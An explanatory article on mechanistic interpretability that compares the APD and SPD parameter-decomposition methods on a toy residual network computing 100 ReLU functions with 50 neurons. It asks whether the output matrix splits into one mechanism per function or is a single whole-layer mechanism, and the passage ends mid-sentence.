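# How reliable are neuron-level decompositions of residual networks? The dispute between per-mapping and whole-layer accounts

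## The network in dispute and how its neurons are measured

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. What each layer does depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Looking at the weights does not reveal how the network arrives at its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work this out by studying the network's internals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes one common approach as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into simpler parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. Much of the difficulty is in the first step, because a trained network does not come with its parts marked.

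The neuron is the obvious candidate for a part. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach its layer and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. In this network, that function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron's weights are a row of the input matrix, W_in, that determines what the neuron responds to, and a column of the output matrix, W_out, that determines where its result goes.

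A residual network adds each layer's result to that layer's input. The running total passed from layer to layer is called the residual stream, and researchers say that neurons read from it and write back to it. Because whatever is already in the stream stays there, a layer only has to supply the difference between the stream's current contents and the required output.

Studying neurons one at a time works well for some of them, but many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation that much of the later work builds on. In superposition, a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction that is only nearly perpendicular to the others. In one example, a network has two dimensions for five features. It represents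 only the two most important features when the features are often active, but when each is zero 90 per cent of the time, it represents all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

Packing features this way causes interference, in which one feature or function produces unwanted output on another because the two share neurons or directions. Sparse inputs reduce this interference because features that are rarely active are rarely active at the same time, and a ReLU can filter out some of the small errors that remain.

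Computation in superposition, as distinct from storing features, means computing more nonlinear functions than there are neurons by sharing neurons among functions that are seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a limited case, with small circuits for the absolute value function. The network in this dispute attracted attention because it appeared to do the same for a hundred functions at once.

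If neurons have mixed roles, a list of neurons makes a poor explanation. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) concede that a neuron-by-neuron description is perfectly accurate, but object that it is needlessly long and uses polysemantic pieces. The group, based at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looks for mechanisms instead. They define these as sets of weights that add up to the network's own weights, with as few sets as possible necessary on any one input and each set as simple as possible.

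Their illustration is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in a single mechanism, which might involve neurons scattered over several layers. Changing the mechanism's weights changes the output on an input that calls for the fact. On any other input, researchers should be able to set those weights to zero without changing the output. Removing or shrinking a part to see whether the output changes is called ablation, and it is the main test in this line of work. The test assumes that a network does not use all of its mechanisms to the same extent on every input, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. If it did, there would be no separable parts to find.

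Other methods leave the weights alone and build a replacement. A transcoder, for example, is a small network with a wide middle layer, which researchers train to imitate what a layer of the original network does to its inputs while keeping most of its own units at zero. The active units are often easy to interpret, but they belong to the replacement. Bushnaq, Braun and their co-authors argue that the replacement's different mathematical form makes it hard to connect the explanation to the original network's weights.

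### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

Braun and colleagues built their test network to be small enough to inspect completely. It takes 100 inputs. Each input is zero with probability 0.99, and otherwise has a random value between −1 and 1, every value being equally likely. On average, then, one input is active at a time. For every input x_i the network should produce

y_i = x_i + ReLU(x_i)

which doubles a positive input and passes a negative one through unchanged. An input of 0.5 should come out as 1, and an input of −0.5 as −0.5. Each of these functions from input i to output i is a mapping, so the network has 100 mappings to learn.

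The inputs first pass through an embedding matrix, W_E, which gives each of them a random direction of length one in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. A single layer of 50 ReLU neurons then reads from the stream and adds its result. Finally an unembedding matrix, W_U, recovers 100 outputs by measuring how far the stream points along each of the original 100 directions. W_U is just W_E with its rows and columns swapped. Training leaves both of them fixed and adjusts only W_in and W_out. Written out in full, the network computes

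y = W_U W_E x + W_U W_out ReLU(W_in W_E x).

The first term is the direct path, which bypasses the neurons. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical overlap of around 0.03 (one divided by the square root of 1,000). The direct path therefore delivers roughly x_i, the first half of the target, at output i, plus a little cross-talk from other active inputs. The neurons have to supply the second half, the ReLU, and there are half as many neurons as ReLUs.

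A thousand dimensions are far more than 100 inputs need. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, explain that the embedding is meant to keep the inputs from lining up with single coordinates of the stream, which gives decomposition methods a harder and more realistic test. Braun and colleagues chose a wide stream because narrower ones brought more interference and a worse result, and they kept the embedding fixed because that made it easier to calculate what a network without any sharing would score.

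### The score to beat

Such a network would give one neuron to each of 50 mappings and do nothing about the other 50. On the first 50 it makes no error. On the rest it leaves out the ReLU, and the cost of that is easy to work out. Training penalises the squared error, and the missing amount is ReLU(x). When x is negative nothing is missing. When x is positive the squared error is x², whose average between 0 and 1 is 1/3; Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use this figure as their do-nothing level for positive inputs. Half of the active inputs are positive, so a missed ReLU costs

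½ × 1/3 = 1/6

on average. Half the mappings cost 1/6 and half cost nothing, and the mean is 1/12, or 0.0833.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) give the same derivation in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. They specify that 0.0833 is a loss per active input, meaning the ordinary mean squared error divided by the probability that an input is active. With a probability of 0.01, the raw error would be about 0.00083. The calculation treats the direct path as exact and ignores its cross-talk, so it is an idealised benchmark for the real network.

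It may seem that sharing neurons should beat this benchmark without much effort, but the simplest way of sharing only ties with it. Suppose that each neuron handles two mappings. It reads both inputs with weight 1 and writes to both outputs with some weight a. When one of the two inputs has a positive value x and the other is zero, the active mapping receives ax where it should receive x, and its idle partner receives ax where it should receive nothing. The squared errors add up to

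(1 − a)²x² + a²x²

which is smallest when a is one half. The total is then x²/2. Averaged over positive and negative inputs, this comes to 1/12 again. Every mapping is now half right, where before 50 were perfect and 50 were missing, and the loss is the same.

The trained network reaches about 0.06. It also treats its inputs alike. When Braun and colleagues set input 42 to 1 and all other inputs to zero, output 42 was about 1.6 against a target of 2. The direct path supplies about 1 of that, so the neurons supply roughly 0.6 of the ReLU. The other 99 inputs gave similar results. A network that had dedicated its neurons would have 50 outputs close to 2 and 50 close to 1.

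Braun and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the squared-error penalty. Larger output weights would bring output 42 closer to 2 but raise the overall loss. The two-mapping calculation has the same trade-off, since increasing a helps the active mapping but hurts its partner. Braun and colleagues also found that the neurons contributed more than the direct path did to the small unwanted values at the other outputs.

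Bhagat and colleagues have traced the network's advantage over the benchmark to the cross-talk that the embedding adds. Before that, its low loss and even treatment of all 100 inputs suggested that it had found an efficient way to share neurons. Braun and colleagues suspected from the start that the network's solution might not depend on sparse inputs as much as computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

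### Neuron contributions

To see which neurons take part in which mapping, Braun and colleagues calculate a set of neuron contributions. For mapping i these are

(W_U[i,:] W_out) ⊙ (W_in W_E[:,i])

where ⊙ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry. The right-hand factor is about reading. W_E[:,i] is the direction that stands for input i in the stream, and multiplying it by W_in gives 50 numbers, one for each neuron, that measure how strongly a unit of input i drives it. The left-hand factor is about writing. W_U[i,:] is the direction along which the network reads off output i, and multiplying it by W_out gives another 50 numbers, which measure how much one unit of each neuron's activity adds to output i. A neuron gets a large contribution only if both numbers are large. One that responds strongly to input i and sends its result elsewhere scores close to zero, and so does one that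 writes to output i without responding to input i.

With 100 mappings and 50 neurons, there are 5,000 contributions. If each neuron were dedicated to one mapping, 50 contributions would equal 1 and the rest would be zero. In the trained network, several neurons make sizeable contributions to each mapping. Bhagat and colleagues trained their own equivalent version and found that the neurons together supply around 70 per cent of each ReLU, close to the roughly 60 per cent in the original.

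If a neuron's reading and writing weights are both negative, their product is positive even though the neuron is inactive when input i is positive and so does not help compute the ReLU there. This should not affect the measurements much, because Bhagat and colleagues found that the reading weights are mostly non-negative. When input i is 1 and all others are zero, the contributions of neurons with non-negative reading weights add up to exactly what the layer delivers at output i. The contributions do not include input i's effect on the other 99 outputs.

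A smaller network, with invented rather than trained weights, shows how the formula works. It has three inputs, two neurons and no embedding, so the neurons read the inputs and write to the outputs directly. W_in has the rows (1, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 1, 1), and W_out has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). For each mapping, the reading weights are a column of W_in and the writing weights are the matching row of W_out.

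| Mapping | Reading weights (neuron 1, neuron 2) | Writing weights (neuron 1, neuron 2) | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Neuron 2 responds to input 1 with half strength but writes nothing to output 1, so its contribution to mapping 1 is zero. By this measure, only neuron 1 contributes to mapping 1, only neuron 2 contributes to mapping 2, and both contribute equally to mapping 3. The two neurons' contributions to each mapping add up to 1, so when a single input is active, the neurons together produce exactly the right ReLU at the corresponding output.

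### Splitting the two matrices

The example also shows how a matrix can have more parts than neurons. Setting the second and third columns of W_in to zero leaves a rank-one matrix, which is a nonzero matrix whose rows are all multiples of the same row. A rank-one matrix responds to a single direction in its input and produces output along a single direction. This one responds to input 1 and drives the two neurons with strengths 1 and 0.5. The second and third columns give two more rank-one matrices in the same way, and the three add up to W_in.

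That makes three parts in a matrix with only two rows. Standard factorisations such as singular value decomposition cannot produce this split, because they give no more parts than the rank of the matrix, which is two here. Methods that look for mechanisms in weights therefore need to allow for more parts than a matrix has rows or columns. On an input where only x_1 is active, the second and third parts multiply zeros, so removing them changes nothing and they are idle by the ablation test.

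The dispute centres on two methods. Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and the toy network in the same paper in January 2025. In June, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) applied a successor, SPD, to the same network in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* and measured its neurons with the same contribution formula. All three had worked on the first paper, so the group is partly disputing its own earlier result. The input side has been little disputed. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a later variant that searches only for the mechanisms behind a chosen set of inputs. When the target was inputs 5, 10 and 15, it recovered exactly three mechanisms in W_in.

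Both APD and SPD split W_in by mapping into 100 parts, one for each input. They differ on W_out. APD split it into about 100 parts that roughly match the mappings, while the SPD result suggests that the whole matrix is a single mechanism.

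## The per-mapping account: one mechanism for each function

According to the per-mapping account, W_out is built the same way as W_in. Each mapping has its own mechanism, which reads input i, spreads it over several neurons and gathers the result at output i. With only 50 neurons, the mechanisms have to overlap, so a single entry of W_out may be the sum of small contributions from many of them. But if the mechanisms are simply added together, a method that splits weights into a sum should be able to separate them.

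Lee Sharkey, a co-author of the APD paper, used similar terms to describe what the method should find in a June 2025 interview with Filan, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. APD's result is the main evidence for the per-mapping account. How much it supports the account depends on what the method rewards and on whether the parts it produces can work without one another.

### Three requirements

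Braun and colleagues call their candidate mechanisms parameter components. Their definition of a mechanism sets three requirements for these components: faithfulness (they add up to the network's weights), minimality (few are needed on any one input) and simplicity. A component contains a piece of every weight matrix in the network, and its complexity is the sum of the ranks of those pieces.

A decomposition can meet any two of the requirements and still be useless. Sharkey gives the example of treating the whole network as a single component. This decomposition adds up exactly to the original network and never uses more than one component, but it explains nothing, and only the simplicity requirement rules it out. The neuron-by-neuron description fails the minimality requirement, because an input that uses many neurons needs many components.

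Faithfulness also prevents a decomposition from splitting one mechanism into many. Suppose that a layer only applies one linear transformation. A transcoder trained on that layer can keep improving its score by using more units, each active on a narrower range of inputs, although the layer has no such divisions. Apollo Research argues in its summary of the APD paper that a well-tuned APD would leave the transformation as one component, because the extra pieces would no longer add up to the original weights. The group has kept the faithfulness requirement in its later work, and Bushnaq and colleagues still impose it in VPD.

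The account therefore does not imply that every matrix can be divided. Sharkey told Filan that if a network rotated its internal representation in the same way on every input, APD should return the rotation as a single component, because every input would need all of it. On this account, W_out can be divided because different inputs need different parts of it.

### The shortest description

Braun and colleagues derive minimality and simplicity from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest one. Here, the data are which components the network used on a given input, and how strongly. If there are C components and each strength takes α bits to write down, listing all the strengths takes Cα bits. When most strengths are zero, it takes fewer bits to list only the active components, each of which needs log₂C bits to identify it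 and α bits for its strength. In an illustrative case with 128 components and 8 bits per strength, the full list takes 1,024 bits, while a list with one active rank-one component takes 15.

Components of higher rank need more numbers, one for each rank. The cost of describing an input x is then

L(x) = sum over active components of (log₂C + α × total rank)

This formula also determines when two pieces should count as one. Merging two rank-one pieces that are always active together saves the bits needed to identify one of them, but if they are often active separately, merging them wastes bits on the piece that is not in use. The balance depends on α. When α is zero, everything merges back into the original network, and as α grows without limit, everything splits into rank-one pieces.

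The formula shows why the per-mapping account is attractive for the toy network. When one input is active, a per-mapping mechanism has rank one in W_in and rank one in W_out, so describing it takes 7 + 2 × 8 = 23 bits. If W_out is a single mechanism of rank 50, describing it takes 7 + 50 × 8 = 407 bits on every input, and the piece of W_in adds another 15. The per-mapping description is about eighteen times shorter, but it can be used only if the other 99 parts of W_out are unnecessary on that input.

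The size of the advantage also depends on counting ranks, a step in the derivation that is open to question. A reader of Apollo Research's summary pointed out that APD computes one strength for each component, whatever its rank, so it is unclear why the description should include several. The reply was that the mathematics works out but is unsatisfying, because it is hard to say what the recipient would do with the extra numbers. Without the rank term, the per-mapping description in the example takes 15 bits and the other takes 30, which is a much smaller advantage. It seems fairer to treat low rank as a sensible definition of simplicity than as a requirement that follows from description length.

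### How APD finds the components

APD begins with a set of randomly initialised components, each with as many weights as the part of the network being decomposed. In the toy network, W_in and W_out have 50,000 weights each, so a component has 100,000. Braun and colleagues did not decompose the embedding and unembedding matrices. Training then repeats the same steps for each batch of inputs.

The network first processes the batch with its original weights. For every output, a backward pass calculates the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. Multiplying these gradients by a component's weights and adding up the products gives an estimate of what removing that component would do to the output. APD combines the estimates for all 100 outputs into one number, the component's attribution:

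A_c(x) = √[ (1/100) Σ_o ( Σ_w (∂y_o/∂w) P_c,w )² ]

Here o indexes the outputs, w indexes the weights, and P_c,w is component c's share of weight w. Squaring prevents positive and negative effects on different outputs from cancelling.

APD then selects the top k components, those with the highest attributions. It applies the limit to the batch as a whole, so one sample may have three active components and another none. Braun and colleagues set k to an average of 1.28 per sample, or 2,621 active components in a batch of 2,048. They chose a number higher than 1, the average number of active inputs per sample, so that a batch would almost never contain more active inputs than active components.

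The selected components are summed into a reduced set of weights, and the network processes the batch again using only these weights. Training adjusts the components to bring this second output closer to the original one. According to Sharkey, this separates the mechanisms because two half-formed components may both respond to input 7, but one will usually respond slightly more strongly. That one is selected and updated, so it responds even more strongly the next time input 7 appears.

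Four losses guide the adjustment:

- The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of all the components.
- The minimality loss is the squared difference between the outputs of the two passes.
- The simplicity loss penalises the ranks of the active components.
- A further loss compares the neurons' activity in the two passes, because the reduced weights might otherwise reach the right output by a different computation.

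Rank is a whole number, so training cannot reduce it gradually. APD instead penalises a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. The simplicity loss raises each singular value to the power 0.9 and adds up the results. For example, a matrix with one singular value of √2 and a matrix with two singular values of 1 have the same overall size, since the squares add up to 2 in both cases. The penalty is about 1.37 for the first and 2 for the second, so training favours the lower rank. In the one-layer experiment, the simplicity loss had a weight of 10 and the other losses a weight of 1.

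### What counts as inactive

Braun and colleagues count the unselected components as inactive on an input only if the output stays the same when any combination of them, including all of them, is partly or fully removed.

They give an example of what could go wrong otherwise. Suppose someone trains 99 networks to do 99 tasks that the original network can do, without looking at its weights. The hundredth component is whatever is left after subtracting those 99 sets of weights from the original. The 100 components add up exactly to the original network, and each of the 99 tasks needs only one of them, yet the components may have nothing to do with how the original network works. Removing some of the 99 while keeping the leftover component reveals the problem, because the leftover component was built to cancel weights that are no longer there.

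Checking every combination of components during training would take far too long. APD instead uses gradients as an estimate and runs the network only with all the unselected components switched off. Gradients measure the effect of small changes, but removing a component can be a large change. Braun and colleagues expect this mismatch to cause problems in some larger networks, especially in attention layers, where the gradient can nearly vanish when one item is strongly favoured. Apollo Research reports that in early experiments, mostly on a small hand-built network, removing components one at a time gave attributions similar to the gradient-based ones.

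Both the sum and the strict test assume that mechanisms combine by adding their weights. Braun and colleagues call this assumption parameter linearity and say that only experiments can settle whether it holds in ordinary networks. Their theoretical support comes from Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), which describes a way of packing many small networks into a larger one. How many fit is limited by their total number of weights, not neurons. Some of the mathematics was wrong. *Circuits in Superposition 2* explains that errors in the original construction grew too much from layer to layer, and offers a modified version. The mistake concerned networks with several layers, so it matters less for the one-layer network. Neither construction shows that training would lead a network to organise its weights this way.

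### The one-layer result

Components often "die" during APD's training, meaning that no input activates them anymore. Braun and colleagues therefore started with 130 components, hoping that 100 would survive and each would implement one mapping.

To check the result, they calculated the neuron contributions of individual components, using the formula for the whole network but replacing the full W_in and W_out matrices with each component's pieces of them. For each mapping, they compared the original network with the component that had the largest contributions. Each mapping had a component that relied on the same neurons as the network.

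This comparison depends on W_out as well as W_in. Contributions multiply reading by writing, so a component that contained the right piece of W_in but nothing from W_out would score zero everywhere. However, the comparison measures only the path from input i to output i, so a component could match well there and still write to other outputs.

The match was not exact, and Braun and colleagues say they would not want it to be. The network's contributions come from the full matrices, in which all the mechanisms overlap. Some of the network's contribution to output i may therefore come from weights that belong to other mappings but also affect output i. On the per-mapping account, this is interference, and a component for mapping i should leave it out. Whether an explanation may leave out something the network does is itself disputed.

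This reasoning could excuse any mismatch, but Braun and colleagues do not apply it to every one. Interference should raise some contributions and lower others, whereas the components' contributions also tended to be too small. They call this shrinkage and count it as a defect rather than a result of filtering.

### Removing half of the components

A stronger test is to remove components and see what the network still does. Braun and colleagues set input 42 to 1 and every other input to zero, then ran the decomposed network 10,000 times, removing a random half of its components each time. They kept the component for mapping 42 in some runs and removed it in the others.

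Removing half of the other components changed the layer's output only slightly when component 42 was kept, but a great deal when it was removed too. The same pattern appeared on inputs drawn from the training distribution. The error relative to the original network's output stayed fairly low when the components for all the active inputs were kept, and rose sharply when they were removed.

The result on the output side matters most for the dispute. The other mappings' pieces of W_in are inactive on this input, as in the three-input example, but the neurons that respond to input 42 also serve other mappings, so their activity reaches the other components' pieces of W_out. If W_out were an indivisible block that APD had cut up arbitrarily, losing half of the pieces should have removed a large share of output 42.

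Still, this test does not prove that the network's own mechanisms divide in the same way. Anyone can divide an output matrix by which output each part writes to, and removing the parts for other outputs will then leave output 42 nearly intact. The removal eliminates the small unwanted output that the network produces elsewhere. The test shows that APD found a division of W_out that works with half the pieces missing, if losing that interference is acceptable.

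In both sets of runs, the errors also had two peaks, one lower and one higher, which a clean division would not produce. Braun and colleagues attribute this to components that serve a second mapping in addition to their main one. Suppose that component 42 implements most of mapping 42, but component 17 implements some of it. When component 42 is kept, the error on mapping 42 is low if component 17 is also kept and high if it is removed. When component 42 is removed, the error again depends on whether component 17 is kept, because component 17 can make up for part of the loss. Most components, then, had specialised in one mapping, but a good number had not done so completely.

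### Two layers

Braun and colleagues repeated the experiment on a network with the same task and the same total of 50 neurons, split into two layers of 25. This network can compute part of a ReLU in each layer, and many mappings used neurons in both.

This case shows an advantage of defining a mechanism by what it does rather than where it is. An APD component contains a piece of every matrix, so one component can hold a whole mapping even when its computation is spread over two layers. A method that examines one layer at a time would find two halves and have to join them afterwards. Starting from 200 components, APD again produced components that matched individual mappings and used the right neurons in both layers. The half-ablation test also gave similar results.

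The division was less clean than before, with more components serving two mappings. One possible difficulty is that APD's simplicity penalty depends on how a mechanism is distributed over layers, which Braun and colleagues raise as a general problem with the method. A mapping computed in one layer needs a rank-one piece in each of two matrices, but if it is spread over two layers, it needs a piece in each of four. The penalty can therefore be higher for the second arrangement even if both compute the same function.

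One variation on this experiment gives the per-mapping account some of its best support. When Braun and colleagues limited each component to at most rank one in each matrix, the mixing almost disappeared. A rank-one piece reads from one direction and writes to one direction, so it cannot fully carry out two separate mappings. The decomposition still worked under this limit, which suggests that the mixed components came from the way APD searches and that the network did not need them. But the limit also partly determines the result, because a component restricted to rank one in W_out could never contain the whole of a rank-50 matrix. The variation therefore cannot count as evidence against W_out being a single mechanism.

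### Shrinkage and tuning

Shrinkage is easiest to measure in the small superposition models that Elhage and colleagues introduced, because the correct components are known. Braun and colleagues compared the components they found with the correct columns of the weight matrix. The directions matched almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.996, where 1 means that two directions are identical. But the components were too short, at about 89 per cent of the correct length in a model with five features and 94 per cent in one with 40. They suspect that the components shrink because smaller weights lower the simplicity penalty, even though reproducing the output requires full-size weights.

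Braun and colleagues trace much of the shrinkage in the 100-mapping network to the choice of k. A value of 1.28 leaves about 28 surplus components for every 100 inputs, which APD uses to spread some mappings over more than one component. When they allowed only one component at a time, many mappings were still accurate, but a noticeable minority had large errors. These tended to be the mappings that had used extra components during training. Lowering k to 1 reduced this problem, but more components then carried out two complete mappings.

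APD also needs a lot of tuning to work at all. Apollo Research describes the training as "painfully brittle". Braun and colleagues found that learning rates, batch sizes and the number of training steps made little difference, whereas the loss weights mattered a lot and k somewhat less. Training was most brittle in their smallest models and in the hand-built network, for which they show a result picked from many runs. It was less brittle in larger toy models, which gives some hope that the problem comes from the heavy interference in very small networks. Bushnaq and colleagues, who introduced SPD, are harsher and write that APD recovers the right mechanisms only within a very narrow range of settings.

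This sensitivity is a problem for the per-mapping account because of how the group picked its settings. Sharkey told Filan that they could search for a suitable k because, in a toy model, they already knew which mechanisms the method ought to find. That is a reasonable way to test whether a new method can work, but a poor way to discover what a matrix contains, since a search for settings that produce 100 mechanisms will tend to end with 100 mechanisms. Although the expected answer was hardly in doubt for W_in, it was in doubt for W_out. Bushnaq and colleagues say they originally thought it equally possible that W_out was a single mechanism, as SPD's results later suggested.

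## The whole-layer account: one mechanism for the output matrix

On the whole-layer account, W_out is one linear map with no separate parts for separate mappings. It carries the activity of all 50 neurons back to the residual stream, and the network uses all of it whichever input is active. The evidence for this comes from SPD. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD went wrong on W_out because k was badly chosen. SPD has no k, and it also differs from APD in how it builds the parts and decides whether the network needs them.

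### Rank-one pieces

An APD component contains a full-sized piece of every matrix, so the 130 components for the toy network come to 13 million numbers. SPD builds each matrix from rank-one pieces instead, which Bushnaq and colleagues call subcomponents:

W^l ≈ Σ_c U_c^l (V_c^l)ᵀ

Here l indexes the matrices and c indexes their subcomponents. Subcomponent c reads from the direction V_c and writes to the direction U_c. In the toy network, each subcomponent takes 1,050 numbers, 1,000 for the stream and 50 for the neurons, so 100 subcomponents for each of the two matrices take 210,000 numbers. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, and W_in needs more.

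SPD's pieces are all rank one, the simplest a piece can be, so SPD doesn't need APD's simplicity loss, which had made APD's components too small. In the small superposition models where APD's components had 89 and 94 per cent of the correct length, SPD's had 99 and 101 per cent.

The drawback is that a mechanism that has higher rank or spans several matrices is now split into subcomponents that someone has to regroup. Bushnaq and colleagues had no algorithm for this. They grouped subcomponents that were active together, and considered this easy because they knew the mechanisms in their toy models.

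### Predicting what the network can lose

APD estimated each component's importance from gradients and kept the top k. SPD trains a very small network for each subcomponent to predict its causal importance. This network receives a single number, which measures how strongly the activity reaching the matrix points along the subcomponent's reading direction:

h_c(x) = V_c · a(x)

The term a(x) is the residual stream for W_in and the activity of the 50 neurons for W_out. The small network has 16 hidden neurons in the one-layer experiment, and a final step limits its output to between 0 and 1.

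The result, g_c(x), is the causal importance. When it is 0, SPD should be able to remove the subcomponent entirely without changing the output. When it is 1, SPD has to keep the whole subcomponent, and when it is 0.95, SPD can remove up to 5 per cent. SPD doesn't require anyone to choose in advance how many subcomponents an input needs.

To test these predictions, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask:

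m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c, with r_c drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

A subcomponent with an importance of 0 can therefore have any strength from zero to full, and one with an importance of 0.8 can have any strength from 0.8 to full. The toy network then processes the input with the masked weights. If a predicted importance was too low, the output changes, and training adjusts the prediction or the subcomponent. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, published by Goodfire, the interpretability company that the three researchers had joined, compares the procedure to Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower without toppling it.

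SPD comes closer than APD did to the strict test of inactivity because it tries a new combination of partial removals at every step. The group first used an early version of this random masking only to check its results, until Stefan Heimersheim suggested training on it. Random masks also let nearly every subcomponent learn from every input, including subcomponents that the small networks wrongly rate as unimportant. Sampling can still miss a damaging combination, and VPD later added masks that an adversary selects to do as much harm as possible.

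### The four losses

The faithfulness loss is the same as in APD, with the squared differences averaged over all N weights:

L_faithfulness = (1/N) Σ_l Σ_ij (W^l_ij − Σ_c U^l_ic V^l_cj)²

The second loss replaces APD's comparison between the full network and the top k components. It measures how far the output moves when SPD masks every matrix at once:

L_reconstruction = (1/S) Σ_s D( f(x | W′(x, r_s)), f(x | W) )

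W′ stands for the masked weights and S for the number of random draws per step; one draw was enough. D is a measure of how much two outputs differ, such as mean squared error.

Masking everything at once makes this loss noisy, so a third one masks one matrix at a time and leaves the others intact, with L as the number of matrices:

L_layerwise = (1/LS) Σ_l Σ_s D( f(x | W¹, …, W′^l, …, W^L), f(x | W) )

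SPD has no direct counterpart to APD's loss on the neurons' activity.

With only these three losses, the small networks could predict an importance of 1 for everything and never make a mistake. The fourth loss therefore penalises importance itself:

L_importance = Σ_l Σ_c |g_c^l(x)|^p

In the toy network p is 2. SPD minimises the weighted total

L = L_faithfulness + β₁ L_reconstruction + β₂ L_layerwise + β₃ L_importance

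with β₁ and β₂ set to 1 and β₃ to 0.00001 in the one-layer experiment. β₃ has taken over some of the role of k, since it controls how hard SPD tries to do without subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues found it much more forgiving, although Goodfire concedes that the method is still noticeably sensitive to its settings.

### One hundred parts and fifty

Bushnaq and colleagues started with 100 subcomponents for each matrix. In W_in, each subcomponent ended up corresponding to a single mapping. When they set one input to 0.75 and the others to zero, only the subcomponent for that input was active.

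W_out was split into 50 subcomponents, and in the same test many of them activated together whichever input was used. Fifty is the smallest number of rank-one pieces that can add up to a rank-50 matrix. The individual pieces do not mean much, because many other sets of 50 would add up to the same matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore interpret them as one mechanism of rank 50.

The tests used positive inputs. Because the neurons' reading weights are mostly non-negative, a negative input leaves most neurons at or near zero, and very little reaches W_out. All 50 pieces should then be close to inactive, and they would still switch on and off as a group.

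SPD kept W_out whole even though the importance penalty favours splitting it, which supports the whole-layer account. If W_out had a part for each mapping, an input with one active value would need two subcomponents, one in each matrix, instead of the 51 it needs with W_out whole. SPD had enough subcomponents to give every mapping its own part of W_out, so at this setting the reconstruction losses must have outweighed the considerable reduction in the importance penalty that splitting would have brought. A stronger penalty does split W_out into about one piece per mapping, but with larger errors.

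Bushnaq and colleagues give further reasons for trusting SPD over APD. SPD's subcomponents do not partly serve a second mapping, as many of APD's components did, and their neuron contributions match the network's more closely. The first reason is a fair one as far as W_in is concerned. The second is weaker than it looks, because the two papers calculated the contributions differently. APD's figures came from a component's own pieces of both matrices, whereas the calculation for SPD uses one subcomponent of W_in but the whole of W_out:

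max over c of (W_U[i,:] W_out) ⊙ (U_c V_cᵀ W_E[:,i])

where U_c V_cᵀ is a subcomponent of W_in. Nothing has been taken away on the output side, so there is nothing there to shrink or filter out. The match would be just as close if W_out did consist of 100 separate mechanisms.

### Why every piece is needed

The invented network with three inputs and two neurons shows why the whole-layer account treats W_out as one mechanism. Setting input 1 to 1 gives the neurons activities of 1 and 0.5. The row of W_out that writes to output 3 is (0.5, 0.5), so output 3 receives 0.75 through interference, although input 3 is zero. If we treat this row as the output mechanism for mapping 3 and remove it, output 3 drops from 0.75 to 0. By the ablation test, the mechanism was therefore in use on an input unrelated to mapping 3.

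Splitting the matrix differently does not help. A piece needed only for mapping 3 would have to output zero both when the two neurons' activities are (1, 0.5) and when they are (0.5, 1). Every pattern of activity in two neurons is a linear combination of those two, so the piece would always output zero.

The same reasoning applies to 50 neurons and 100 mappings, as long as the activity patterns for any 99 inputs together span all 50 dimensions. W_out then cannot be divided exactly by mapping. W_in is different because it reads from a stream of 1,000 dimensions, where 100 directions can all be independent. A participant in the online discussion of the SPD paper pointed out that independence is enough to read each input without interference, even if the directions are not perpendicular. Bushnaq replied that a trained network might not learn to do this perfectly.

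APD's division of W_out must therefore be approximate, and it leaves out interference. This makes the SPD result a little less of a discovery than it seems, because the result depends on how much the output is allowed to change. If the output has to stay almost exactly the same, W_out cannot be divided by mapping.

### An inserted identity matrix

Bushnaq and colleagues also tried SPD on a matrix that they knew to be a single linear map. They used the superposition models of Elhage and colleagues, in which a matrix W squeezes many features into a few dimensions and its transpose recovers them. Between the two steps they inserted an identity matrix, I, which passes every number on unchanged:

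x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀ I W x + b)

The smaller model had five features in two dimensions, and the larger one had 40 features in ten. Every feature passes through I, so we can ask the same question about I as about W_out, which is whether it contains a part for each feature or is just one map.

A transcoder would keep dividing such a map into narrower features as it gained units, a problem called feature splitting. The number of parts therefore depends on the transcoder's size, and Goodfire notes that training larger transcoders on the same model does not lead to a single true decomposition.

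SPD had 20 subcomponents available for each matrix in the smaller model. It used five for W, one per feature, and two for I, and the rest shrank to almost nothing. In the larger model, it used 40 for W and ten for I. In both models, SPD used the smallest number of rank-one subcomponents that could sum to the matrix I. APD could not find these mechanisms.

The smaller model also shows why the spare subcomponents didn't help. Its five features point to the corners of a pentagon. Suppose SPD had split I into five pieces, each copying one feature's direction and ignoring the direction at right angles to it. At full size, the pieces would add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix, so each would have to shrink to 0.4 of its size to satisfy the faithfulness loss. The piece for feature 1 would then pass on only 40 per cent of feature 1, and the other four would have to supply the rest. All five pieces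 would be active whenever feature 1 was, which would incur a higher penalty than having two active.

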